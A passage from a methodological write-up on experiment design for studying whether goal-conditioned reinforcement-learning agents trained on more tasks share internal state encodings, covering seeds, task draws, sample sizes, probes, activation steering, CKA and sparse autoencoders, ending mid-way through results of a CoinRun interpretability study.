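The best training settings may also differ with breadth. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned their broadest permutation networks on 20 examples of new tasks and compared them with untrained networks. Pretraining gave an advantage of 11.7 percentage points at one learning rate and 3.0 at another. Tuning the learning rate on the 1,000-goal agents and using it throughout may handicap the ten-goal agents. A researcher should try the same number of settings at each breadth and check whether the result holds when all agents share the same settings.

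### The order of training

When an agent trains on all its goals from the start, no goal comes first, but many training methods introduce goals gradually. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that goals learnt early can persist through later training.

They trained 12 agents to reach an object in small mazes, giving each agent an object with a different combination of colour and shape. They then copied these agents and trained each copy on a red or black object for another three million steps, which gave 96 more agents. To test which objects the agents had learned to prefer, they put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object was reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

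After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first object, even when the second object lacked them. If both objects shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the order of the objects could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

The order of the training stages may still have a fairly small influence overall. Brown and Young also built a model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. They used one training seed per agent, so the effect for any particular pair of objects is uncertain. They also measured choices instead of internal variables.

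Researchers can avoid most of this problem by sampling from all of an agent's goals throughout training. If the agents can't learn unless goals are introduced gradually, researchers can randomise the order separately for each run. Order will then add to the variation between runs, but it won't consistently favour one breadth.

### Agents that grow alike because they share tasks

When the pool of tasks is finite, agents trained on more tasks also share a larger fraction of them, which complicates claims about convergence. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 goals and gives each agent a random selection. Two agents with ten goals each will share 1% of their goals on average. The overlap rises to 10% with 100 goals each and 50% with 500. With all 1,000, the two training sets are identical.

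Large selections from one pool of tasks hardly differ, so the agents' activations could grow more similar with breadth merely because the agents are training on mostly the same tasks. This overlap also reduces the variation between selections, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

Disjoint task sets remove this artefact. Meng and colleagues divided 32 properties of permutations into two pools of 16, and Park compared city models that had no training task in common. Disjoint sets also limit breadth, because two agents with equally many goals from a set of 1,000 can have at most 500 each.

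The researcher also has to remove duplicate goals that differ only in wording. "Put the key next to the ball" and "put the ball next to the key" are the same goal, so they shouldn't end up on opposite sides of the split. Less obvious relationships can remain. In Meng and colleagues' collection, for example, counting a permutation's "descents" gives the same answer as counting the "recoils" of its inverse. The reward distances from the previous section can help find nearly equivalent goals, but they wouldn't detect a relationship like this one, which appears only after transforming the input.

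An experimenter could measure the effect of overlap by training pairs of agents on 100 goals each and varying the number of goals they share from none to 100. If the similarity between the agents hardly changes, overlap can't explain much of a trend across breadths. If similarity rises steeply with overlap, only comparisons between agents with no shared goals are informative about the effect of breadth.

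### Task draws and training seeds

Two agents with 100 goals each can differ because they received different goals or because they started from different weights. If a researcher makes T task draws and trains S seeds on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{T} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{TS}$$

where V_draw is the variance between draws and V_seed is the variance between seeds trained on the same draw. Extra seeds shrink only the second term.

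Suppose a score for sharing has a standard deviation of 0.06 between draws and 0.04 between seeds (both invented), and the researcher can do 15 runs at each breadth.

| Task draws | Seeds per draw | Standard error | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.061 | Can't be estimated |
| 3 | 5 | 0.036 | ± 0.16 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.029 | ± 0.08 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.019 | ± 0.04 |

Fifteen draws with one seed each give an interval about a quarter as wide as three draws with five seeds each. The smaller standard error roughly halves the width. The multiplier that converts a standard error into an interval roughly halves it again, falling from 4.30 for three draws to 2.14 for 15, because more draws give a better estimate of the spread.

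A researcher who trained five seeds on each of three draws and treated the 15 runs as independent would typically calculate a standard error of about 0.017, less than half the correct figure.

Training one seed per draw doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the draws and how much from the seeds. Meng and colleagues' permutation experiments have this limitation because each of their three seeds used a different split of the tasks. A good compromise is to make 12 draws and train a second seed on three of them, which also takes 15 runs and gives a standard error of about 0.020. Three repeated draws give only a rough estimate of seed variance, but the researcher can combine the estimates across breadths if the variance looks similar.

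There is some evidence that the sample of training goals causes more variation in results than the seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) randomised each source of variation 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the training data caused more variation than changing the initial weights or any other random part of the learning procedure. A sample of goals is only loosely analogous to a sample of data, so a sweep should make its own estimates of the variance from each source.

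The invented seed variance may be a little low. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports between-seed variances in the success rates of goal-conditioned agents in four simulated environments. These correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.035 to 0.075. A measure of internal sharing could vary more or less than success rates do.

Two training runs with the same seed can give different results. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that GPUs and machine-learning software can introduce randomness that the seed doesn't control.

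### Pairing runs across breadths

A researcher can often estimate the difference between two breadths more precisely by pairing their runs. Each pair has as much in common as possible, and she analyses the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs as

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)$$

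where Y₁ and Y₀ are the two scores in a pair. Pairing therefore helps if the scores tend to rise and fall together, and makes the estimate worse if one tends to rise when the other falls.

With the invented figures and 15 runs at each breadth, the standard error of the difference is 0.026 without pairing. Pairing lowers it to 0.019 if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, and raises it to 0.030 if the correlation is −0.3.

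Sharma tested pairing runs by seed in a simulated economy, comparing government policies trained with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero. But the two versions differed by a single policy instrument, and runs with the same seed tended to settle into similar tax systems. Agents trained on ten goals and agents trained on 1,000 receive different training from the first few episodes, so their scores may be much less correlated.

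Nested goal sets could provide some of the missing correlation. If a particular draw of ten goals happens to encourage sharing, a set of 100 that contains those ten may do so too, though the other 90 will dilute the effect.

Matching the initial weights and the sequence of layouts across agents as well requires a separate random-number generator for each. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes how a single generator fails when two networks differ in size. Initializing them uses different amounts of random numbers, so the environment then starts the two agents in different places even though they have the same seed. In a sweep, the choice of goals also needs its own generator.

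Pairing and disjointness together use up goals quickly. XLand-MiniGrid has 2,415 "put X next to Y" goals, so 15 draws with no goals in common could have only 161 each. The researcher could instead make the sets disjoint only within each pair of agents whose activations she compares, which allows up to 1,207 goals per agent. Different pairs would then share goals, so their scores wouldn't be fully independent.

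### How many runs to train

The usual calculation for two unpaired groups gives the number of runs in each as

$$n = \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the squared bracket is about 7.85. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through the case where σ is 0.05. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

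In the invented example, with a new task draw for every run, σ is about 0.072. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in the sharing score would take about nine runs at each breadth, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 33. Pairing runs whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the larger number to 17. These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the spread from a pilot of about ten seeds. The estimate will be rough. If ten roughly normal scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.034 to 0.091, and the required number of runs could be anywhere from half to more than three times the calculated figure. Planning for a standard deviation above the pilot's estimate is safer.

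Published studies often use very few seeds, which can leave their results uncertain. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, extended about 90% either side of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals for competing methods overlapped for most of training, so their ranking was unclear. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed.

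### Failed runs

Scores are often skewed because a few runs fail completely. In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of agents did far worse than the rest. A researcher who trained ten agents would have a 60% chance of seeing no failures, in which case they would overestimate the average score and underestimate the variation.

The interquartile mean can hide failures because it discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining results across many tasks, where a few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. On 26 Atari games, it gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median, which needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable.

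In a sweep, the interquartile mean is a good way to combine scores across many goals but a bad way to combine runs at a single breadth. If eight of ten agents have a sharing score of 0.9 and the other two have 0.1, the mean is 0.74, but the interquartile mean is 0.9 because it drops the two low scores.

The researcher can use a bootstrap to compute a 95% interval for either statistic. She resamples her task draws with replacement, keeping all the seeds of each draw together, until she has as many draws as she started with. She then recalculates the statistic, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If she resampled individual runs instead, the interval would leave out most of the variation between draws. Three task draws give only ten distinct resamples, and Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three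 runs.

Failed training runs are a particular problem if they are more common at some breadths. Narrow agents sometimes never earn a reward on hard tasks, so a low average sharing score could reflect agents that learned nothing. Researchers should report the fraction of runs that reached the success threshold, and the sharing score both for those runs and for all runs.

The share of successful runs needs its own confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which remain informative when every run succeeds. If all 50 seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 92.9% to 100%. If 18 of 20 broad agents and 12 of 20 narrow agents reached the threshold, the intervals would be about 70% to 97% and 39% to 78%.

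Comparing only successful runs introduces some bias, because the 12 narrow agents may have had easier goals or luckier initial weights. Replacing failed runs with new seeds until enough succeed would introduce the same bias and hide it. Low variance between seeds isn't always reassuring, since agents that all fail will have very similar scores.

### Choosing the outcome before training

Measuring six state variables in four layers requires 24 tests for each pair of breadths. If breadth had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. Six breadths give 15 pairs to compare, which further increases the chance of a false positive.

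*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, while controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Both make real effects harder to detect, so the researcher would need more runs. She can avoid many of these extra runs by choosing one main test, such as testing whether sharing of the key's position in the last layer rises with breadth.

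The choice of checkpoint can also distort a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues describe an Atari comparison in which the scores reported for an algorithm called CURL were the best it reached at any point in training, while those reported for other algorithms were final scores. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, its results were far above those reported for CURL. A sweep that picked the checkpoint with the most sharing from each run would have the same problem, particularly if the broad agents had more checkpoints to choose from.

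The researcher can use pilot runs to choose the layer where probes work best and a success threshold that most agents can reach, and then discard those runs. If she reported the score she used to choose the layer, it would probably be too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Before the main runs begin, the experimenter should write down the main test and the smallest difference that would count as an effect. She should also fix the measure of breadth, the checkpoint, the number of draws and seeds, and the treatment of failed runs. She can still examine other variables and layers afterwards, but any findings from them need to be tested on new agents.

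## Testing whether a state variable is encoded, used and shared

To infer whether an agent keeps one record of the key's position or several, a researcher can record the agent's activations, or change them and watch what the agent does. Recording is easier, but it supports weaker conclusions.

### Reading a variable with a probe

To find out whether a layer encodes the key's column, she runs the trained agent and saves the layer's activations at every step (perhaps 256 numbers), along with the true column from the simulator. A linear probe predicts the column as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. She chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

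$$\sum_j \left(w^\top a_j + b - f_j\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where a_j is the list of activations at step j, f_j is the true column, and λ sets the strength of a "ridge" penalty on large weights. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of the weighted sum.

The usual score, R², compares the probe's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average column. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does as well as that guess, and negative for one that does worse.

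Consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. Holding out whole tasks avoids this. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. The probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off each square, if at all. For most squares the answer is "never," so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that gives each possible answer equal weight. The same kind of score is needed when probing for whether a door is locked, if the door stays locked for 95% of an episode.

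### What a probe has to beat

A high score on new tasks doesn't show that training produced the encoding, because the agent's observation may already contain the variable, as it does in Kinetix. Some baselines help to rule this out:

- **Raw observation.** If a probe on the agent's input does as well as a probe on its activations, the network may only be passing the key's position along.
- **Untrained network.** A network with random weights preserves much of its input, and a recurrent one also retains traces of earlier observations.
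- **Shuffled labels.** A probe that learns from the wrong columns should do no better than guessing the average. If it does, the test set probably overlaps with the training set.

In Sokoban, probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board, because the board doesn't show the agent's future pushes. The closest equivalent for a state variable is something the agent saw earlier but can't see now, such as a key. The researcher could limit the agent's view to nearby squares and score the probe only at steps when the key is out of sight.

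How she shuffles the labels also matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps the labels of whole sequences, which preserves their order in time. In a goal-conditioned agent, a probe might also detect the current goal and predict the key's usual location for that goal. Shuffling the labels only among steps with the same goal would expose this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that might only be detecting how far a language model has got in its reasoning, and all 50 of the paper's main probes outperform that control.

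Flexible probes can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a made-up task, such as predicting a label randomly assigned to each square. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the made-up one. On one grammatical task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

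But low selectivity can come from how the network represents a variable rather than from a fault in the probe. Suppose the agent has one unit for each square, which is active when the key is there. A linear probe could then learn any labelling of the squares, including a random one, so selectivity would be close to zero even though the network represents the key's position explicitly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this kind of objection after its own method scored 74% on random labels.

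A linear probe can also miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A nonlinear probe may find the variable, or may compute part of it itself. Researchers should therefore report results from both kinds of probe and use probes of the same size on the baselines.

Even a probe that passes all these checks can rely on a coincidence in its training data. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control model for the fraction of a task remaining. Their first probe had an R² of 0.95. But when they kept the camera images the same and changed the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, the probe's output hardly changed. Its output probably depended on the images alone.

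They then trained a probe on examples with changed instructions, which they labelled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary examples was only 0.33. It may also have learned to detect a mismatch between instruction and image rather than measure progress. In a sweep, this problem would affect variables that depend on the goal, such as the distance to the target object.

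### Finding a direction the network uses

To change the key's column inside the network, the researcher needs to know which direction in the activations encodes it. The probe's weights seem to supply this, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed that they can be a poor guide. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

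$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the variable, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, and n is the number of samples.

Suppose the researcher has 10,000 samples and has rescaled the column to a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a direction that tracks the column perfectly and has a standard deviation of 2. Another direction is unrelated to the key and has a standard deviation of only 0.01, but by chance its covariance with the column is about 0.0001. With no penalty, the useful direction gets a weight of 0.5 and the useless one gets a weight of 1. With a penalty of λ = 100, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.01.

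Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by editing the direction that seemed to encode a person's birth year. Each edit was meant to make the model predict another person's decade. With no penalty, the squared error after the edit was 13.7, the same as with no edit. With a strong penalty, it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got from a direction trained to make such edits work. Yet the unpenalised probe predicted birth year most accurately on the data it was fitted to. They recommend choosing λ by how well the edits work.

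### Changing the variable inside the network

Suppose the agent is in column 5 and is walking towards a key in column 3, which is out of sight. The researcher adds just enough of the probe's direction to make the probe read 7:

$$\tilde a = a + \frac{7 - \hat f}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

where f̂ is the probe's original reading. If the agent relies on this encoding, it should turn round. To see what the correct response would be, she can replay the episode with the key actually in column 7 and compare the agent's choices. Bhardwaj and colleagues define steerability in this way, as a match between behaviour after the edit and behaviour after the real change.

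A push in a random direction might also make the agent turn round, so she should try random pushes of the same size. She should also check that the edit doesn't affect anything unrelated, such as how the agent avoids walls. A large push can put the activations into a state that never occurs naturally. She can reduce this risk by copying the value along the probe's direction from another episode, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years.

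Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent into forming and carrying out different plans by editing the directions they had found. Bhardwaj and colleagues increased their robot model's encoded progress by 0.2 at the first layer, but probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions didn't resemble those from later in the task.

If an edit at one layer doesn't change an agent's behaviour, the network may still use the variable. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate agents that visited coloured locations in order. They could decode an agent's current subgoal from the middle layers to the last, but steering worked best in the middle layers. Researchers should therefore try edits at several layers.

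The network may also have a second copy of the variable that the edit doesn't reach. Erasing one direction has the same problem, and *Refit the Probe* argues that it isn't a test of necessity. After erasing a direction, the researcher can train a new probe to see whether the information is still available elsewhere.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations corresponding to the objects changed the answer, even though probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but swapping them had no effect on the answer.

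### The IRIS and DIAMOND study

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied both kinds of test to two networks that predict what happens next in Atari games. IRIS converts each image into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that follow. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Both are explicit world models, so their training already required them to predict the environment.

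Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, and took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. These are the best linear scores for Breakout, alongside the baselines:

| R² in Breakout | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
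| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of what the networks learned, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, though the baselines may be too weak. A probe that always predicted the average would score about zero, so scores far below zero suggest that the probes overfitted. Zhang used the same small regularization penalty throughout, and a stronger one might have raised the baselines, and perhaps the main results too.

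Most of the information about the ball in IRIS was present before the transformer, the predictive part of the network. The component that turns images into symbols had an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 while a nonlinear one scored 0.91, so a linear probe alone would have missed the ball there.

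To test use, Zhang pushed IRIS's fifth-layer activations along each probe's direction while the model was predicting Breakout. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhang measured change with KL divergence, which normally grows with the square of a small push in any direction that has an effect. For evenly spaced pushes, the correlation between the size of a push and its square is also about 0.97. A random direction could therefore have produced the same result, and Zhang doesn't report testing one.

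The experiment also didn't test whether the predictions changed in the right way. IRIS predicts images, so a researcher could shift the encoded ball to the right and check whether the ball in the next predicted image moved right by the same amount while the bricks stayed put. That result would be much better evidence that IRIS uses the encoding as the ball's position.

### Good probe scores with very different success rates

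Probe scores can also stay the same while performance changes considerably. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model that compresses images into 192 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A planner uses the model to predict the results of different action sequences, then picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the compressed image of the goal.

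The models were tested on PushT, where the agent has to push a block into position. The models differed only in their extra training objectives, such as working out which action led from one image to the next. "Rank agreement" is the correlation between the planner's ranking of random plans and their true ranking.

| Training objectives | State R² | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49% |
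| Standard, plus predicting the action between images | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64% |
| All the extra objectives | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Predicting actions between images and towards the goal | 0.90 | 0.41 | 93% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the geometry of the compressed images. For example, suppose a model stores the agent's position at ten times the scale of the block's. A probe could still read both positions perfectly, but the planner could choose the wrong plan. Suppose one plan leaves the block three units from its target and the agent in the right place, while another leaves the block in the right place and the agent one unit away. The second plan is closer to the goal, but the planner computes distances of 3 and 10 and picks the first.

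Rank agreement can't explain the whole gap, since the last three versions have almost the same agreement but succeed between 64% and 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once. These results came after a single pass through the data, and the differences might shrink with more training. After ten passes, the best version succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 96% for the standard one.

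Probes did detect the breakdown when Wang and colleagues removed a term that stops the compressed images from becoming too alike. The R² for state fell to −6.14 and the success rate to 2%. A very low probe score can be a useful warning, though the planner may still use the information poorly when the score is high.

Better predictions don't guarantee better actions either. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained copies of a language model to predict the next observation in a text game of household chores. Some copies learned from the true observations and others from observations from different moments. The mismatched training reduced prediction accuracy from 57% to 27%, but success on a single attempt fell only from 37% to 35%. The original model succeeded 11% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on accurate predictions.

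### One encoding under several goals

To test sharing, the researcher trains a probe for the key's column while the agent's goal is to fetch the ball, then tests it unchanged when the goal is to put the key beside the box. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalisation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that this test holds out whole conditions, whereas ordinary testing holds out some trials from every condition. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) found that learning many tasks, including by reinforcement learning, produced encodings that generalise in this way.

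*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* describes a related test that trains a decoder on three quarters of the possible positions and tests it on the remaining quarter. The researcher could combine the two tests by leaving out both a goal and part of the room.

To keep the states the same under two goals, a researcher can replay the same observations and actions through the network and change only the goal description.

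A low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent has separate encodings. Changing the goal might add a constant to the activations without altering how they encode the key. In a room with eight equally likely columns, a probe whose readings were always three columns too high would have an R² of −0.71, even though the readings followed the key perfectly. Subtracting each goal's average activations, and the average column, would correct this.

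An encoding can also be reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When tested on the position of prey, it was correct 73% of the time for the prey the person was chasing but only 32% for the prey they hadn't chosen. Guessing would give 50%, so the second result suggests that the brain encoded the unchosen prey's position along the same axis but in the opposite direction.

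Comparing the probes' directions can help identify such cases. The cosine between their weights is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In a network of 256 units, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. Noise lowers the cosine between directions that are really the same, so if two probes trained on separate halves of the ball-goal data have a cosine of only 0.7, a cosine of 0.65 between goals is almost as high as she could expect. To compare row and column together, she can compare the planes that their directions span.

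A high transfer score can be misleading too. If the agent's input shows the key, the encoding may transfer because the input doesn't depend on the goal. An untrained network would also pass this test, so the researcher needs to compare the agent's score with an untrained network's. An agent might also always keep two copies of the key's position active, and use one for the ball goal and the other for the box goal. A probe that read the first copy would work under both goals.

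Only an intervention can distinguish that arrangement from real sharing. The researcher finds an edit that makes the agent look for the key in a new place when the goal is the ball, then applies the same edit when the goal is the box. Both goals must require the key, or the agent would have no reason to respond to the edit.

| Does the probe transfer? | Does the edit transfer? | Likely explanation |
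|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses one encoding for both goals |
| Yes | No | The encoding is present under both goals, but the agent relies on another copy under the second |
| No | Yes | The agent uses the same direction, but the goal shifts the activations |
| No | No | The agent has separate encodings, or doesn't encode the variable under the second goal |

When the second goal doesn't require the variable, as with the power supply in the switch example, the researcher has to rely on the probe. She can then conclude that the agent carries the same record under both goals, but not that it uses the record under both.

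Kobayashi and colleagues give a partial example of an edit that works across tasks. They trained one set of changes to the network's activations for each subgoal, such as going to a particular colour. Applying these changes in sequence let the network complete longer tasks with the subgoals in orders it had never seen. But the edits changed where the agent was trying to go, rather than its record of where things are.

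### Comparing separately trained agents

Testing convergence requires a comparison between networks whose units don't correspond. The usual measure is CKA. The researcher shows both agents the same n states and puts their activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per state and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, she calculates

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

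where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives an equivalent description. Each network has a table showing how similar its activations are for every pair of states, and CKA measures how closely the two tables agree.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare networks with different numbers of units, and rotating all the activations of one network doesn't change the result. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA could detect similarity between networks trained from different seeds when several older measures could not.

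However, a few high-variance directions can dominate the score. Suppose two agents both encode their own column with a variance of 10. The first also encodes the key's column with a variance of 1, while the second encodes the box's column with a variance of 1. If the three columns are independent, the CKA is 0.99, even though the first agent doesn't encode the box's column and the second doesn't encode the key's.

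*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicate copies of a variable also affect the score. If two agents encode the same two independent variables equally strongly, but one has ten copies of the first variable, their CKA is 0.77. This matters for a sweep over task breadth because narrow agents might keep more duplicates than broad ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that irrelevant noise can also lower the score.

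Similarity can also come entirely from the inputs. Two untrained networks that only rotate the observation have a CKA of 1. The researcher should calculate the score for pairs of untrained agents to see how much training adds. She can also use states that give the agent the same observation but have different histories, so that any similarity must come from memory. The goal description is another shared input, so it is safer to calculate CKA separately for each goal.

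Finally, the ordinary CKA formula gives scores that are too high when there are few states. Unrelated random noise in two networks of 256 units each would give a CKA of about 0.34 on 500 states and about 0.02 on 10,000. Corrected versions of the formula reduce this bias. Running the same set of probes on every agent is a better way to test whether agents encode the same variables, because CKA compares the geometry of their activations.

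### Does testing by intervention assume its own conclusion?

Richens and colleagues argue that these methods risk circular reasoning. A researcher who edits an encoded variable expects the agent to act as if the world had changed. But according to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that responds well to changes in the world must have a causal model. So if the researcher has to assume that the agent responds consistently, she has already assumed most of what she wants to show.

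One reply is that she can measure consistency instead of assuming it. The edit to the robot model's progress and the unpenalised edits to birth years both failed, so the test can give a negative result. When an edit succeeds, it is evidence about how the agent responds, and the theorem could then help explain what follows.

This reply works better for claims about use and sharing than for the claim that the agent has a world model. The theorem requires good decisions under a wide range of changes, and a few successful edits to the key's position cover very little of that range. An agent could also pass by following a fixed rule that maps each encoded key position to a direction to walk. It would use the encoding, and might share it across goals, without predicting what any action will do, so passing does not show that it has a world model.

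The objection is stronger when the researcher trains a direction to produce the behaviour she expects, because a flexible enough search may succeed even if the agent doesn't normally use that direction. She should test the result on new states and goals, and run the same search for a false relationship, such as one that sends the agent left whenever the encoded key moves right. If the search for the false relationship works equally well, the original result is little evidence that the agent uses the direction.

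Richens and colleagues also point out that a probe can make it unclear whether a model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together. Simple probes and good baselines reduce this problem. A successful edit reduces it further, because the agent's own network produces the behaviour after the edit.

### Finding variables without naming them first

All of these tests start with the researcher's list of variables. If she looks for the key's row and column, she may not notice that the agent instead encodes how many moves away the key is. Unsupervised methods look for structure in the activations without labels.

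The most common method for finding variables the researcher might not have thought to test is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of the agent's activations by adding together a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The researcher looks at the states in which each feature is active. One feature might be active whenever the key is behind the agent, for example.

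She still has to interpret the features, and several interpretations may fit the same states. The autoencoder is also trained to keep few features active, which affects the features it learns. Representing the key's position takes one active feature if each square has its own, but two if rows and columns have separate features. The autoencoder might therefore learn a feature for each square even if the agent stores rows and columns. Changing the dictionary's size or random seed may also change the features, so she should check which ones recur.

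To study sharing, she should train one autoencoder on activations from all the goals, because separate autoencoders could find different features under each goal even if the agent's encoding stayed the same. She could then replay the same states under different goals and check whether the same features are active.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that a feature can be easy to interpret and help rebuild the activations accurately without affecting behaviour. The autoencoder can also leave out a variable that accounts for little of the activity. A researcher can check for this omission by testing whether her original probe still works on the rebuilt activations, and she can test whether the agent uses the features by editing them.

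Kobayashi and colleagues avoided labels in another way. They trained a second network to steer the first, and the changes it learned to make corresponded to meaningful subgoals. They designed the second network to hold each change for a while before switching to another, which suits subgoals. A state variable such as the agent's position changes at almost every step, so finding it would probably require a different assumption.

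## What existing sweeps found inside trained networks

A 2020 study of CoinRun is probably the closest existing work to a breadth sweep that looks inside reinforcement-learning agents. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of the game and judged how easily a person could interpret what each network had learned. Because every level has the same goal, the study can't show whether an agent shares an encoding between goals.

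### More levels and more readable features

The agents had no memory and learned through PPO, a common algorithm that trains one output to choose actions and another, called the value function, to predict future reward. The researchers split the activity of a middle layer into eight features and measured how much each one raised or lowered the predicted reward. Two of the researchers then rated the features without knowing how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the prediction in a sensible way. For example, background objects shouldn't change the prediction.

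They trained two agents at each breadth. The percentages below are averages over both agents and, for the ratings, both raters.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
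| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
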